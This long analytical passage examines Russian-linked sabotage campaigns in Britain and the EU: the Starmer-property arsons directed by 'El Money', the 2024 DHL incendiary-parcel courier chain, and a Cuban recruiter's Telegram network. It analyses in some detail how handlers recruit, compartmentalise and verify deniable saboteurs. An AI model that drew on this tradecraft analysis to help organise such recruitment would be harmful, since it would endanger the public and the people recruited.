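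The argument from the wording is more convincing than the comparison with the burglar. Stealing the medicine harms the patient whoever ordered the theft, but a warehouse fire does no more damage when the client is a foreign state than when it is a business rival. The judge answered that terrorism does a further kind of harm. The companies' owners had been attacked for their political beliefs, and they and other supporters of Ukraine were likely to feel threatened long after the fire. That harm is real, but the men who caused it had no means of foreseeing it. The judge said that a recruit's ignorance would reduce the effect of the terrorist connection on his sentence, and she described the connection as a "moderate" aggravating factor for Mensah, Rose and Asmena.

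Because of the label, the three also received a special sentence for "offenders of particular concern". They must serve the whole of their custodial terms for the arson and will be subject to notification requirements for 15 years. Deliberately not asking what a job is for therefore gives a recruit only limited protection in an English court, although few people who answer an advert are likely to know that.

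### Lavrynovych and "El Money"

Lavrynovych was 21, had no criminal record and was desperate for money. In the Central Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks* of June 2026, Mr Justice Garnham accepted that Lavrynovych could not always feed himself properly and wanted to pay for his father's medical treatment in Ukraine. A psychological report found that his intellectual functioning was significantly low. Journalists at Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty found that he had advertised for work in a Telegram jobs chat, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Three British men found guilty of Wagner-linked arson attack in London*.

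A Russian speaker who called himself "EL" contacted Lavrynovych in the autumn of 2024, and Lavrynovych saved the contact in his phone as "EL Money". The early jobs were similar to those in Poland. Lavrynovych put up posters and sprayed anti-Islamic graffiti in Muslim neighbourhoods, then covered vehicles in black paint. According to Henrys's *Arson attacks on Starmer property 'plotted by Russian-speaking ‘El Money' contact'*, the two exchanged more than 300 messages over seven months, which the prosecutor said showed a "good working relationship".

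The offers rose from £500 for painting a car to £2,000 for burning Starmer's old one, according to Daniela Richterova, an intelligence scholar who watched the trial. *‘You Attacked the Home of a Very High-Ranking Individual in Britain’* (Richterova, 2026) reports that when an online acquaintance warned Lavrynovych that there had to be a catch, he replied, "It's england, no one cares." According to Sky News, Lavrynovych told the jury that he was offered £3,000 in cryptocurrency to burn the car, and that he refused until El Money said he knew where Lavrynovych lived and that it "might be dangerous" for him. Prosecutors said the messages showed that he acted for money and not out of fear. The judge did not count any threat in his favour and said he had been "happy to do whatever [El Money] wanted".

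El Money wanted a film of the burning car, so Lavrynovych begged his friend Stanislav Carpiuc, a hotel worker, to record it on a phone. Carpiuc told the jury that he had refused and called the idea "stupid", according to Pennink in *Starmer arson accused told friend plan was ‘stupid’, court told*. But he was willing to find somebody else, and he put Lavrynovych in touch with Petro Pochynok. The judge found that Carpiuc knew exactly what the plan was, but that Pochynok did not know what he was going to help with.

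The two men met in Countess Road, north London, in the early hours of 8 May 2025. Lavrynovych set the car alight and handed Pochynok his phone. Pochynok filmed for two seconds, then put the phone down and ran away when he realised what was happening. Until then he had been an unwitting helper, and the jury later acquitted him of conspiracy. Not telling him about the arson had got him to the scene, but it also meant that nobody found out beforehand whether he would take part.

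The fire destroyed the car, worth about £17,500, but El Money thought the job had failed. He complained that the film was two seconds long and did not show a car on fire, and he suspected it was fake. There was no news report to confirm the fire, because investigators did not at first regard it as suspicious, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Two men convicted of arson attacks on north London properties* (2026). El Money sent Lavrynovych back the next day to film more, but by then the car had been moved and Lavrynovych got nothing.

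He accepted the next job anyway. On 11 May he went to a house in Ellington Street, messaged El Money to confirm the address, and set fire to the front door. Someone inside had to escape onto the roof. The film was again poor, dark and mostly recording the sound of matches being struck, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The following night he set fire to the door of Starmer's own house in Countess Road, where the prime minister's sister-in-law was living with her family. She struggled to breathe as the house filled with smoke, which woke her nine-year-old daughter. Lavrynovych said he had been told both houses were empty. The judge did not believe him, and said anyone who looked around those streets would have expected people to be asleep there.

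El Money was still waiting for news coverage and complained that there was not a single article. "It's all dead quiet so far," he wrote. When reports did appear, he promised to send the cryptocurrency and told Lavrynovych for the first time that he had attacked the home of a very high-ranking person. Police arrested Lavrynovych on 13 May, the day after the last fire, and he was never paid. Four days later they caught Carpiuc at Luton airport, about to board a flight to Romania.

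In June 2026 the jury convicted both men of conspiracy to commit arson. It also found Lavrynovych guilty of recklessly endangering life at the two houses, but cleared him of intending to do so, according to Garden Court Chambers' *Acquittal on key charges in Prime Minister arson attack case*. He was sentenced to seven years and will spend up to four years and eight months of that in custody. Carpiuc, who had tried to collect the payment and was never promised more than £100 for himself, received two years. The judge gave Carpiuc's age as 22 and counted it in his favour. Police and prosecutors say he was 27, which matches the date of birth they give, 15 July 1998.

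### What the court found about Russia

Garnham made no finding that Russia had ordered the fires. He called Lavrynovych a "useful idiot" and a pawn for "some unknown cause". During the trial he had directed the jury not to speculate about El Money. He described El Money as the central figure in the case but said very little was known about him.

The prosecution brought no charges under the National Security Act, so it did not have to prove that a foreign power was involved. It had to show that the defendants had agreed to set fires and had been reckless about the danger to life. It told jurors that El Money's identity and motive did not matter. James Scobie KC, defending Lavrynovych, said it must be frustrating that no part of the case had looked into "the devil in the background".

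Helen Flanagan, the head of counter-terrorism policing in London, said there was no evidence that a state had backed the attacks, referring to evidence that police had gathered rather than classified intelligence. Dominic Murphy, who oversaw the early investigation and has since retired, told the Associated Press (AP) that El Money was "likely to be in Russia" and used methods very similar to those of Russian intelligence. He said prosecutors sometimes cannot show intelligence to a jury without revealing how the services obtained it. When the AP asked whether the British government blamed Russia, the Home Office did not answer.

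On the day of the verdicts, the BBC went further than the court and named El Money as Evgeny Lyukshin, a 23-year-old who had studied at MGIMO, the Moscow university that trains Russian diplomats. The Insider's *“Young Russian diplomat” behind the 2025 arson attacks* summarises the findings of the BBC and the *Financial Times* and adds its own. It confirmed that Lyukshin's father is an adviser at the Russian foreign ministry, and found that both are registered at an address where the state has housed employees of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Lyukshin did not reply to The Insider's questions, and nobody has charged him. The Russian embassy denied involvement in a statement to the BBC, according to The Week's *How Starmer arson attacks became a nexus for misinformation*.

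The reporters also looked into the posters Lavrynovych had put up. They advertised Direct Action, a supposed British far-right group that offered its followers money for burning police cars. People in Russia were running it and sometimes gave themselves away by leaving Cyrillic letters in English posts. The *Financial Times* linked the group to NoName057(16), a pro-Russian hacking collective that the United States has described as state-sanctioned.

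This evidence makes it likely that the orders came from Russia and that El Money was not working alone. It does not show who, if anyone, in the Russian state instructed him. Even if the BBC identified him correctly, he could have been an intelligence officer, a paid helper or an enthusiast with official connections. In some messages, El Money claimed to have access to NATO and CIA documents through his father's work, which resembles Earl's boasting about his own importance.

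### A volunteer and a jobseeker

Both men wanted money, although only Lavrynovych needed it. Earl's share of the Leyton fee was small compared with what he seems to have made from selling drugs. The judge attributed his conduct to "simple and ugly greed" and thought his enthusiasm for Russia might have been role play. She also said he really believed he was part of something significant, which may help explain why he kept offering to do more. A channel full of war propaganda attracted him, whereas an advert aimed at people short of cash might not have.

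Because Earl knew what the work was for, he could look for recruits, discuss targets and carry on without detailed instructions. But this also exposed his principals when police opened his phone and found the link to Wagner. Lavrynovych was less useful because someone had to give him each address, but he could tell detectives very little about his employer, and his messages led them only to a nickname.

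The handlers also supervised the two men differently. Earl had enough freedom to burn a warehouse before anyone had approved the date. El Money chose the targets, checked that Lavrynovych was at the right door and sent him back when the footage wasn't good enough. With this supervision, Lavrynovych attacked the right buildings, but he still lacked a reliable cameraman and still filmed poorly in the dark.

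In both cases news coverage served as a second proof of completion, and for El Money it seems to have mattered more than the film. A newspaper report is hard for a recruit to fake. But whether one appears depends on editors and on what the police choose to announce, so a recruit can do everything asked of him and still get no coverage, as happened with the car.

Neither handler paid in full, but this did little to deter the recruits. Lavrynovych went on to set fire to two houses after earning nothing for the car. Reeves kept talking to Earl at least partly because he hoped to recover what he was owed. To a recruit who is owed money, doing another job may look like the best chance of getting it. In the Metropolitan Police's *Two men convicted of conspiracy to commit arson* (2026), Flanagan warns anyone tempted by such offers that "you will not get paid as you are promised".

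What investigators could prove about the principals also affected the sentences. Asmena stayed in the car at Leyton and must serve seven years in custody. Lavrynovych set three fires, two of them at the front doors of houses where people were sleeping, and will serve less than five years. The gap is partly due to the much greater damage at the warehouse, which put that offence in a higher category under the sentencing guidelines. But the Leyton judge could also treat the fire as connected to terrorism because Earl's phone showed who had ordered it, and Garnham had no such evidence about El Money.

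## The parcel fires of July 2024

In the summer of 2024, Russian military intelligence allegedly had about a dozen people carry a package around the Baltic states for almost a month and then send its contents abroad as four parcels. Such an operation is much harder to arrange from a distance than burning a car or a warehouse, which takes one night and a few people who can travel together.

Prosecutors say Aleksandras Šuranovas, a Lithuanian in his fifties, sent the parcels from Vilnius on 19 July. Two went by DHL cargo plane towards Britain and two by DPD lorry to Poland. According to the indictment, as reported in Daily Baltic's *Court begins reviewing recordings in DHL incendiary parcel case* (2026), the parcels contained shoulder massagers and body-care products, with incendiary devices hidden inside. One parcel caught fire at Leipzig airport early the next morning, shortly before DHL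 was due to load it onto a plane. Another burned in a lorry trailer near Warsaw on 21 July, and a third caught fire in a DHL warehouse in Birmingham on 22 July. The fourth, also bound for Poland, failed to ignite, and Polish officers intercepted it.

The Leipzig fire could have brought down an aircraft. In August 2026 a DHL employee told the court in Vilnius that only a delay had prevented a fire on board, according to n-tv's *Verspätung verhinderte Feuer an Bord von DHL-Frachtflugzeug* (2026). Sytas reported for Reuters that Lithuanian investigators believe the plotters ultimately wanted to cause explosions on cargo flights to the United States. None of the four parcels was going there, but Euronews (2026) reported that the plotters had also sent test parcels to the United States and Canada, and that investigators had found two more in Amsterdam.

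Most of what is publicly known about the couriers comes from a six-month investigation by reporters in Poland, the Baltic states and the Russian exile press. *Revealed* (Weiss and Kopaleishvili, 2025) and *Crossing NATO Lines* (Flis, Gielewska and colleagues) draw on intelligence documents, sources in European law enforcement, and interviews with relatives and one of the suspects. The two accounts differ in places, and no court has yet ruled on the route they describe.

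### A favour for the commander

In early summer 2024 Nikolai Zagorodny telephoned Andrei Baburov. Both men lived in St Petersburg and had served in the Soviet navy with Aleksandr Miroshnikov, who later commanded a nuclear submarine. Zagorodny said that Miroshnikov, now ill with cancer, needed someone in Latvia to pick up a package. He said the package was for relatives who could not get to Riga and wanted to collect it in Vilnius. Baburov remembers hearing that it weighed a few kilograms and held either medicine or neck massage pillows.

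Baburov, who runs a logistics company, felt he could not refuse his old commander. He passed the request on to Vasily Kovacs, a Ukrainian in his early sixties who lived in the Latvian countryside and had traded in electronics, bred horses and worked on merchant ships. Kovacs had never served with the others, but Baburov was his son's godfather. Kovacs hesitated, then agreed.

The parcel had started its journey in Narva, an Estonian town on the Russian border. For *An Old Acquaintance From Russia Contacted Me*, Pihlak and Roonemaa (2025) spoke to Eldar Salmanov, a 67-year-old retired businessman who had once run a freight company there. He said a business acquaintance he had known for about ten years had contacted him from Russia and asked him to send a parcel to Latvia. His partner, Gelena Gusseva, posted it in her own name and paid with her own card. Salmanov said nobody had paid him and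 he had acted "only out of good will". He would not name the acquaintance or explain how the parcel had reached him, so it is still unclear who brought it to Narva.

Kovacs collected the parcel in Riga on 27 June and drove it to Vilnius with two nephews, who had come to Latvia as refugees from the war. No relatives came to collect it. According to Baburov, Kovacs was angry about the wait and left his Land Cruiser unlocked so that the recipients could take the parcel themselves. When he came back, it was gone.

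### The courier who got lost

Vyacheslav Chebanenko, a 33-year-old Ukrainian living in Warsaw, had taken the package. He had spent more than five years in prison in Ukraine and took orders from a Telegram account called "Jarik Deppa". The next day he carried the package to a rented flat in Vilnius and divided the contents into four parcels. On Jarik Deppa's instructions, he then armed the devices and left. Šuranovas was supposed to collect the parcels and send them the same day.

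Šuranovas got lost in a newly built complex next to a large arena and couldn't find the flat, according to LRT's *How Vilnius became the hub of GRU’s parcel bomb plot* (2025). Jarik Deppa had to send Chebanenko back to disarm the devices and put everything back into a single package.

A coordinator on Telegram could only send Šuranovas directions, whereas someone on the spot could have walked him to the door. While the directions failed, four armed devices lay unattended in a residential building. The plan recovered because Chebanenko was still near enough to return and was willing to handle the devices again. A recruit hired for one errand might already have left the country or stopped answering messages.

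The network's secrecy may have made the mistake harder to correct, because a participant who was lost could not easily call someone who knew the way. Prosecutors said the organisers kept the participants strictly apart, according to LRT's *Lithuania says it busted Russian-linked network that planned terror attacks in Europe* (2025).

### Three weeks of detours

After the failure, the package went on a second and much longer journey. It ended in Vilnius, where it had been on 28 June.

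| Date | Journey | Who carried it | Who asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July | Vilnius to Kaunas | Chebanenko | Jarik Deppa |
| 9 July | Kaunas towards Poland | Vladislav Barkov, 37, a Ukrainian | Jarik Deppa |
| 12–13 July | Moldova to Riga | A tourist coach, met by Aleksandr Katser's stepson | Baburov |
| 17 July | Riga to Vilnius | Kovacs and his nephews | Baburov |
| 17–19 July | Vilnius to Kaunas | Barkov | Jarik Deppa |
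| By 19 July | Kaunas to Vilnius | Vladyslav Derkavets, 27, a Ukrainian | An account called "Warrior" |
| 19 July | Vilnius to the DHL and DPD offices | Šuranovas | Probably Jarik Deppa |

The reporters lost track of the package for several days after 9 July and could not establish how or why it got to Moldova. By then it certainly contained the devices, so the coach to Riga carried passengers with the devices in its luggage hold.

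Baburov was supposed to arrange the next collection through Kovacs but couldn't reach him, apparently because he had been hurt in a motorcycle accident. Baburov turned to Katser, a former submarine helmsman in his seventies who lived in Riga, and sent him old photographs of the two of them in the navy. Katser agreed to help and sent his stepson to the bus station after midnight.

Kovacs was well enough to make the last trip from Riga, but he was now suspicious. He wondered why massage pillows needed so many couriers when anyone could have posted them. A relative told reporters that Kovacs refused at first but gave in because the request came from his son's godfather.

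At the second handover in Vilnius, Barkov received the package, put it in the boot of a Lexus and left the car in a Soviet-era garage in Kaunas. Derkavets had travelled more than seven hours from Katowice, in southern Poland, to fetch it. He had been convicted there of laundering money for someone he met on Telegram. He drove the package back to Vilnius, armed the devices, repacked them as four parcels and gave them to Šuranovas. This time Šuranovas was in the right place, and he sent the parcels under a false name.

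The delay also brought more people into the operation. The June plan needed Salmanov and Gusseva, Kovacs and his nephews, Chebanenko and Šuranovas. By 19 July, at least four more people had handled the package or arranged for someone to collect it, and each of them could later talk to the police.

The coordinator gave Šuranovas the same job again, even though Šuranovas's last mistake had stopped the operation. He probably had few other people in Vilnius who would post such parcels and whom he trusted not to go to the police. If he could easily have hired capable strangers, he would have had little reason to keep Šuranovas, though he may have thought that Šuranovas had learned his lesson.

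### Officers, a coordinator and couriers

The reporters identified Jarik Deppa as Yaroslav Mikhailov, a 37-year-old Russian from the Rostov region. The FSB had wanted him since at least 2015 for smuggling weapons, explosives or radioactive materials. Flis and colleagues report that the FSB stopped looking for him in 2022, and think Russian intelligence probably recruited him then in exchange for ending his legal problems. A Russian court convicted him two years later, but he seems to have avoided prison. Lithuania has issued an international warrant for him, and the reporters believe he is hiding in Azerbaijan.

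Sources in European intelligence services say Mikhailov did not choose the targets but took orders from the account "Warrior", also known as "VWarrior", run by someone at GRU headquarters. They place this person in the Department of Special Tasks, which the GRU created in 2023. The department absorbed Unit 29155, the team behind the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury. The Dossier Center, a Russian exile research group, and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* report that two of the department's officers, Denis Smolyaninov and Vladimir Lipchenko, were involved in the parcel operation. The EU imposed sanctions on Smolyaninov in December 2024, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s GRU Behind Airport Parcel Bombing Plot, European Intelligence Believes* (2025).

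The operation had three levels. Officers in Moscow decided what they wanted, Mikhailov turned that into errands, and the couriers carried them out without dealing with the GRU directly. Weiss and Kopaleishvili call Mikhailov a "middle manager". Someone like him is useful to an intelligence service because he knows how smugglers work and because couriers who are caught can name only him.

However, the levels were not completely separate. Warrior gave orders directly to Derkavets and to Sergei Yevseev, a Ukrainian who allegedly helped find cars for the operation. Bypassing the coordinator gives an officer more control over an important step, such as the final arming of the devices, but removes some of the protection the coordinator provides.

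In Yaffa's reporting, someone using a similar name, "Warrior2Alpha", told a woman called Anna to fetch a shopping bag from a locker. Three days later he asked her to photograph the contents, which included a toy car, several phones and a pair of vibrators. He then had her leave the bag in another locker at the railway station. Anna had become uneasy, partly because the account's profile showed a pistol and a Russian flag. The name and the contents of the bag suggest a link with the parcel plot but do not prove one. The request for photographs shows how a handler can check remotely that a courier still has the goods.

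Lithuanian investigators have concluded that the GRU organised the parcel attacks. Eurojust's *Joint investigation team disrupts group using self-igniting parcels for terrorist attacks* (March 2026) announced that authorities in five countries had identified 22 suspects who they believe worked for Russian military intelligence. The evidence for the GRU's general role is therefore stronger than the evidence against particular officers, which comes mainly from unnamed intelligence sources and journalists.

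Moscow rejects all the accusations. When Reuters asked about the parcels in April 2025, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov suggested that the story might be fake news or "blind Russophobia".

### Fires at an IKEA and a shopping centre

Mikhailov had allegedly helped to coordinate two earlier arson attacks. On 9 May 2024 a fire broke out at the IKEA store in Vilnius, and a few days later another destroyed Marywilska 44, a shopping centre in Warsaw with more than 1,300 shops. Thousands of traders and their employees lost their livelihoods. In 2025 the Polish and Lithuanian authorities blamed Russian intelligence for both fires and said the same people had set them.

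Investigators attribute both to Daniil Bardadim, a Ukrainian who was 17 at the time, according to Meduza's *Unmasking Moscow’s sex toy bombers* (2025). Lithuanian police caught him on his way to Latvia, where they believe he planned a third attack. A Lithuanian court later convicted him over the IKEA fire.

When police stopped Bardadim, he was carrying incendiary devices of the same type as those in the July parcels. LRT reported that Šuranovas had supplied them. If so, Šuranovas was more than a courier who answered an advert in July, since he had already supplied another recruit two months earlier, and Mikhailov used him again despite that recruit's arrest.

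Polish prosecutors are also investigating a July 2024 fire at a Leroy Merlin home-improvement store in Łódź. Local media had blamed badly stored gardening chemicals, but prosecutors have since confirmed that it was sabotage, and some of the reporters' sources say that Derkavets took part. The damage came to about 200,000 zloty ($56,000), far less than the losses at Marywilska. For a year the public had no reason to think that anyone had attacked the store, so if the fire was meant to frighten people, it achieved little in that time.

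The same names recur in so many of these cases that Weiss and Kopaleishvili think the GRU relied on one criminal network and gave its members new tasks until police caught them. That fits Riehle's objection to the word "disposable" better than the Polish camera case does, because the principal kept using the same men, even though it may not have cared what happened to them.

### What old friendships did that Telegram could not

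Lithuanian prosecutors said that the organisers recruited suspects through Telegram and promised them cryptocurrency. This fits Chebanenko, Barkov and Derkavets, but it leaves out much of the route. Both trips from Latvia to Lithuania depended on Baburov and his friends, and the parcel's first journey, from Narva, depended on a business acquaintance of Salmanov's. Nobody is known to have offered these people money.

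A stranger would have struggled to get the same help. If an unknown account offers someone €500 to drive massage pillows to Vilnius, they will ask why the pillows are worth so much. When an old friend asks for the same thing on behalf of a dying man, the lack of payment makes the request more believable, and questioning it seems rude. Zagorodny's wife told reporters that friends often sent parcels between Russia and Europe this way. War and sanctions had made ordinary deliveries difficult, so people had a good reason to carry things for each other.

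Friendship also deals with several problems that handlers normally have with recruits. Baburov had known Kovacs for years, so he did not need to test him with small jobs or wonder whether he was an undercover officer. He could also expect Kovacs not to steal or abandon the package. When Kovacs became suspicious, Baburov, who was godfather to Kovacs's son, could draw on a personal obligation that a Telegram handler could not.

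But the sailors were much less obedient than paid recruits. They had agreed to help a friend, not to follow a schedule, and they did not know that the package needed careful handling. Kovacs lost patience after a short wait and left it in an unlocked car in central Vilnius. The supply of such people is also limited. When Kovacs had his accident, Baburov had to search his old navy contacts for someone else in Riga, whereas Mikhailov could at least try to hire another stranger.

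Personal ties are also much easier to trace. The police could learn little more than a nickname from a Telegram recruit, but anyone who questioned Kovacs could learn Baburov's real name, and reporters were able to phone him in St Petersburg. The trail then leads to Zagorodny, who has had a stroke and cannot speak, and to Miroshnikov, the commander, who died of cancer in early 2025, so nobody can now ask him who gave him the package or whether he knew what it was for. Flis and colleagues warn that the story about his relatives rests on what Baburov and Zagorodny's wife say, and that Baburov's account of how the package reached Riga differs from what police sources told them. Everyone involved who is still alive would benefit if all the blame fell on Miroshnikov.

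There is little evidence for Weiss and Kopaleishvili's suggestion that Russian intelligence was reviving an old network of agents. Miroshnikov served on a submarine that had carried out secret missions, but that does not show that he was an intelligence agent. A group of friends who did each other favours would have been just as useful, because the GRU needed only one person who could start the chain.

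Even some of the Telegram recruits knew each other. Chebanenko lived in Warsaw with Aleksandr Bezrukavyi, a Russian whom Mikhailov allegedly directed in the test shipments to North America, and Yevseev was their associate. Mikhailov may sometimes have been nearby. He had used two false Ukrainian passports in recent years, and Flis and colleagues write that he "escaped" when Polish police detained the other two, but do not say from where.

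The incendiary devices are the clearest example of something the organisers could not get with messages and money alone. Chebanenko and Derkavets could pack and arm them by following instructions, but designing them takes much more skill. Weiss and Kopaleishvili do not name the person who made them. Flis and colleagues could not tell whether the devices were already in the package when it left Narva or whether someone added them in Lithuania. Searches in Poland and the Baltic states found more explosives and detonators, which prosecutors think may have been for further attacks. So the operation needed at least one person with technical skill, and someone to bring the devices to a place where a recruit could pick them up.

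Coordination was the most remote part of the operation. Mikhailov could tell a man in Warsaw to fetch a package from a car in Vilnius, and could make a new plan when the first failed. But he still needed a supplier for the devices and friends of friends to bring them through Latvia.

### What the helpers say they knew

The men who burned the Leyton warehouse knew they were setting fire to a building but did not know whom they were working for. Kovacs and Salmanov say they did not know they were taking part in a crime, and if that is true, they were fully unwitting helpers.

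Salmanov's best argument is that he and his partner would have been careless to act as they did if they had known about the plot. He pointed out that someone who knew could have sent the parcel under someone else's name or driven it to Latvia. Gusseva used her own name and card, whereas Šuranovas allegedly used a false name three weeks later. Salmanov also said that he had never been to Lithuania, but this does little to support his case because nobody needed to go there to post a parcel in Estonia. If someone put the devices into the package after it left Narva, Salmanov may have sent only massage pillows.

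The evidence about Kovacs is more mixed. Leaving the car unlocked suggests he thought he was carrying something cheap, but it would also have been a sensible way to hand over the package without meeting the next courier. His doubts before the second trip suggest that nobody had told him the truth, but they also show that he went ahead after noticing something was wrong.

More than ten masked officers arrested Kovacs at his home in March 2025. They found a pistol under the kitchen sink, its serial number filed off, and an object that looked like a mobile phone jammer. They also found papers from a criminal case about the murder of a Latvian gangster. Kovacs said that he did not know where the pistol came from and that someone had planted the papers to frame him. None of this connects him with the parcels, but it makes it harder to see him as just a kindly godfather who got caught up in something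 he didn't understand.

Baburov told reporters, "I feel guilty for what happened." Weiss and Kopaleishvili write that he "admitted everything", but he seems to have admitted only to arranging the deliveries. LRT reported that he denied knowing about the explosives. He remains in Russia, where Lithuania cannot enforce its arrest warrant.

Anyone who armed a device could hardly claim not to know it was dangerous, but they did not necessarily know the target or the client. Flis and colleagues found that recruits at this level often had no idea they were working for Russian intelligence.

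### The trials in Vilnius and Warsaw

Five people have been on trial in Vilnius since April 2026. They are Šuranovas, Kovacs, Salmanov, Kovacs's nephew Vadim Borsuk and a man named in Lithuanian reports as Daniilas Jencius. Prosecutors accuse them of organising and planning acts of terrorism as members of a terrorist group, and Sytas reported that they face up to ten years in prison. All five have pleaded not guilty. Police had arrested Borsuk and his brother on a bus in March 2025, then released both. Neither Gusseva, who posted the first parcel, nor Katser is among the defendants.

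The court has placed the defendants under different restrictions while the case continues. In May, three were in custody and two were under lighter restrictions, according to The Baltic Times' *Vilnius court continues hearing in terrorism trial over incendiary device shipments* (2026). Šuranovas, who is accused of sending all four parcels, was out of prison in August, when the court ruled that he must keep wearing an electronic tag, Diena.lt's *Teismas* reported. In June, the court had refused to ease the restrictions on Salmanov, who says he did an acquaintance a favour.

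By September the judges were reviewing video and audio recordings. One video shows a forklift carrying a burning shipment out of a warehouse, and another shows a man packing a parcel. In October the judges heard a recording of someone urging that messages be deleted, according to Diena.lt's *DHL padegamųjų siuntų byla*. Depending on who was speaking, to whom and when, such evidence could matter a great deal, because a helper who believed he was moving pillows would have had little reason to delete anything.

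Five other men, all Ukrainian or Russian citizens, are on trial in Warsaw. Rainsford reported in *Trial starts in case of explosives sent to UK and Poland* that only one of them spoke at the opening, while the others smirked and chatted. In September 2025, Poland was holding Chebanenko, Derkavets, Barkov, Bezrukavyi and Yevseev. Bosnia had extradited Bezrukavyi to Poland that February after rejecting a competing request from Russia. He had been in Bosnia with Wagner-linked instructors, training Moldovans for street demonstrations.

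Bezrukavyi, the Russian arrested in Bosnia, may become an important witness. In August 2026 Radio Svoboda's *Диверсії у Європі. Росіянин почав свідчити у справі про посилки* reported that he had begun to testify. He allegedly took orders from Mikhailov and lived with the man who armed the devices in June, so he could describe parts of the operation that Kovacs and Salmanov never saw. But cooperating defendants have reasons to shift blame, so the court will have to compare his testimony with the messages and recordings.

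Neither trial is likely to put the organisers in prison. Lithuanian officers describe the Vilnius defendants as operatives and intermediaries and say the organisers are in Russia, out of reach. A conviction could still establish whether a foreign intelligence service gave the orders, a question the English court could not settle in the Lavrynovych case.

In August 2026 a German court sentenced a Ukrainian man over what appears to be a separate plot. He received one year and three months for spying for Russia and helping to prepare possible sabotage, according to Europa Liberă Moldova's *Ucrainean condamnat în Germania pentru un plan de a trimite colete explozive*. The Jerusalem Post's *German court convicts Ukrainian man over Russian parcel bomb plot* reported that the court found the Russian organisers had arranged shipments to look for opportunities for later attacks. The Lithuanian and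 Polish cases are therefore probably not the only ones in which couriers moved harmless parcels for a harmful purpose.

### The drone at Leipzig airport, August 2026

In early August 2026 there was another failed attack at Leipzig airport, in which a drone carrying explosives came to rest beside a Ukrainian Antonov cargo plane. German investigators have identified two suspects, described in the title of Zoria (2026) as *A Russian intelligence operative and a Belarusian petty criminal*. According to the investigators' files, one handled preparation and logistics, and the other left a small piece of glove on the drone's control equipment. *Germany attacked by Russian saboteurs, Russia consulate shuts down* (YAC News, 2026) reported that investigators were looking for at least four people and doubted that they would arrest any of them.

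Euronews' *След ДНК связал начинённый взрывчаткой дрон в Лейпциге с делом о взрывах* (2026) reports that a DNA trace connects an explosive-laden drone in Leipzig with the parcel case. *How a failed attack in Leipzig revealed a wider Russian campaign* (Pfahler, Naber and colleagues, 2026) uses leaked or otherwise confidential documents to link drone bombs, incendiary parcels and arson attacks to Russian intelligence. The DNA could mean one person worked on both operations, but it cannot show who ordered them, and no court has heard the evidence.

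It is also unclear whether anyone hired the Belarusian online. If the other suspect is a Russian intelligence operative who helped prepare the attack in person, the arrangement resembled the Soviet practice of pairing a professional with a local helper more than it resembled the chain of couriers who carried the parcels.

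## The 2024 arson group in the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Poland and Romania

In the summer of 2024, while couriers were moving the incendiary parcels around the Baltic states, another group was setting fires elsewhere in the EU. Most of its known members had travelled outside the country where they lived. Eurojust's *Terrorist group responsible for arson attacks across Europe taken to court* (2026), a statement from the EU agency that helps national prosecutors work together, connects cases in four countries. The suspects had the same organisers, used the same methods and wanted to frighten people and hinder support for Ukraine. Eurojust suspected links to a foreign intelligence service but did not name it.

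In September 2026 journalists named Oemis Romagoza Durruthy, a 35-year-old Cuban-born dance teacher who lives in northern Russia, as the man they believe recruited these people. DW in Germany, LRT in Lithuania, RTVE in Spain and ČT in the Czech Republic carried out the investigation for the European Broadcasting Union, according to Lrytas' *Šnipų žaidimai keičiasi* (2026).

### The dance teacher and the coffee farmer's son

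Romagoza runs a Latin dance school called "Made in Cuba" in Petrozavodsk. He married a Russian in 2022 and later became a Russian citizen, which makes his extradition unlikely (Hernandez, 2026, *Romania Issues Arrest Warrant for Cuban Accused of Coordinating Russian Sabotage*). He allegedly called himself "Adrian" or "Dios", the Spanish for God, online.

DW's *Cuban dance teacher ordered EU sabotage attacks from Russia* (2026) quotes several adverts that accounts linked to the teacher posted on Telegram in 2024. One, posted in Russian in a chat about jobs in Poland, offered work as a photographer. Another asked Cubans living in Russia to send a résumé, a phone number and a passport. A third, in Spanish, sought people with military experience in intelligence, logistics and "tactical maneuvers" and promised $1,500 plus a bonus for each operation. That is several times what the Polish railway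 group's handler offered for setting a fire, though recruits may not have received the advertised sum.

Luis Alfonso Murillo Diosa, then 34, came from a family of coffee farmers in western Colombia whose business had fallen into debt after poor harvests. He had spent six years in the army and had since worked as a bodyguard, among other jobs. In early 2024 he decided to enlist in the Ukrainian army, which can pay foreigners at the front a few thousand euros a month. He joined a Facebook group for Latin Americans with the same plan, where Dios contacted him.

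A group of volunteers for Ukraine was a useful place to recruit saboteurs for Russia because many members were ready to travel and take risks for money, and some had military training. Dios did not need them to knowingly change sides. According to UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia*, a Ukrainian summary of the DW report, he introduced himself as a member of a special group and offered "special tasks" in Europe. He arranged the recruit's flights, accommodation and ground transport remotely, and the two never met.

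Murillo landed in Bucharest on 28 July 2024. Dios sent him a satellite image marking a waste-processing plant and an oil well, with instructions to film them and set them on fire. The next day Murillo filmed two oil wells, a gas installation and a waste depot in Ilfov County, which surrounds the capital. Romanian officers arrested him near the waste plant before he had burned anything.

### What rests on leaked documents

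The broadcasters relied on classified court documents, leaked data and dozens of interviews. Officials now support much of the case against Romagoza. Lithuanian prosecutors issued an international warrant for him in January 2026, and a Romanian court issued another on 2 November. The Romanian authorities suspect him of paying Murillo to travel to Romania, identify targets and prepare to destroy them. US prosecutors allege that he orchestrated the Prague attack, coordinated a later one in Lithuania, arranged travel and kept in touch with the people involved (Delgado, 2026, *U.S. Charges Two Cuban Nationals in Russian Plot to Fund Terrorism*). No court has tested any of these allegations against him.

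Other details still depend on the leaked and confidential material, including the approach on Facebook, the satellite image and the broadcasters' estimate that Dios recruited at least a dozen people. Some of these details may come from Murillo, who had an interest in describing a stranger who misled him. The evidence is thinner for Poland. The broadcasters say Dios ordered the fires there, and Hernandez reports that Poland is investigating him, but the American charges and the Romanian warrant, as reported, concern attacks in other countries.

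It is also unclear which service he worked for, if any. Authorities in Lithuania, Poland and Romania attribute some of the operations to the GRU. US prosecutors charged Romagoza alongside Yuri Khrameev, a 63-year-old former Russian intelligence colonel, and Khrameev's son Kirill, an FSB officer. The prosecutors describe the network as "one arm of the Russian Federation's apparatus" for attacks abroad, according to NPR's *DOJ charges Russian agents with plotting attacks, including in US* (2026). Two services may have shared the same people, or the investigators may disagree. The Cuban government denies any part in the network's activities.

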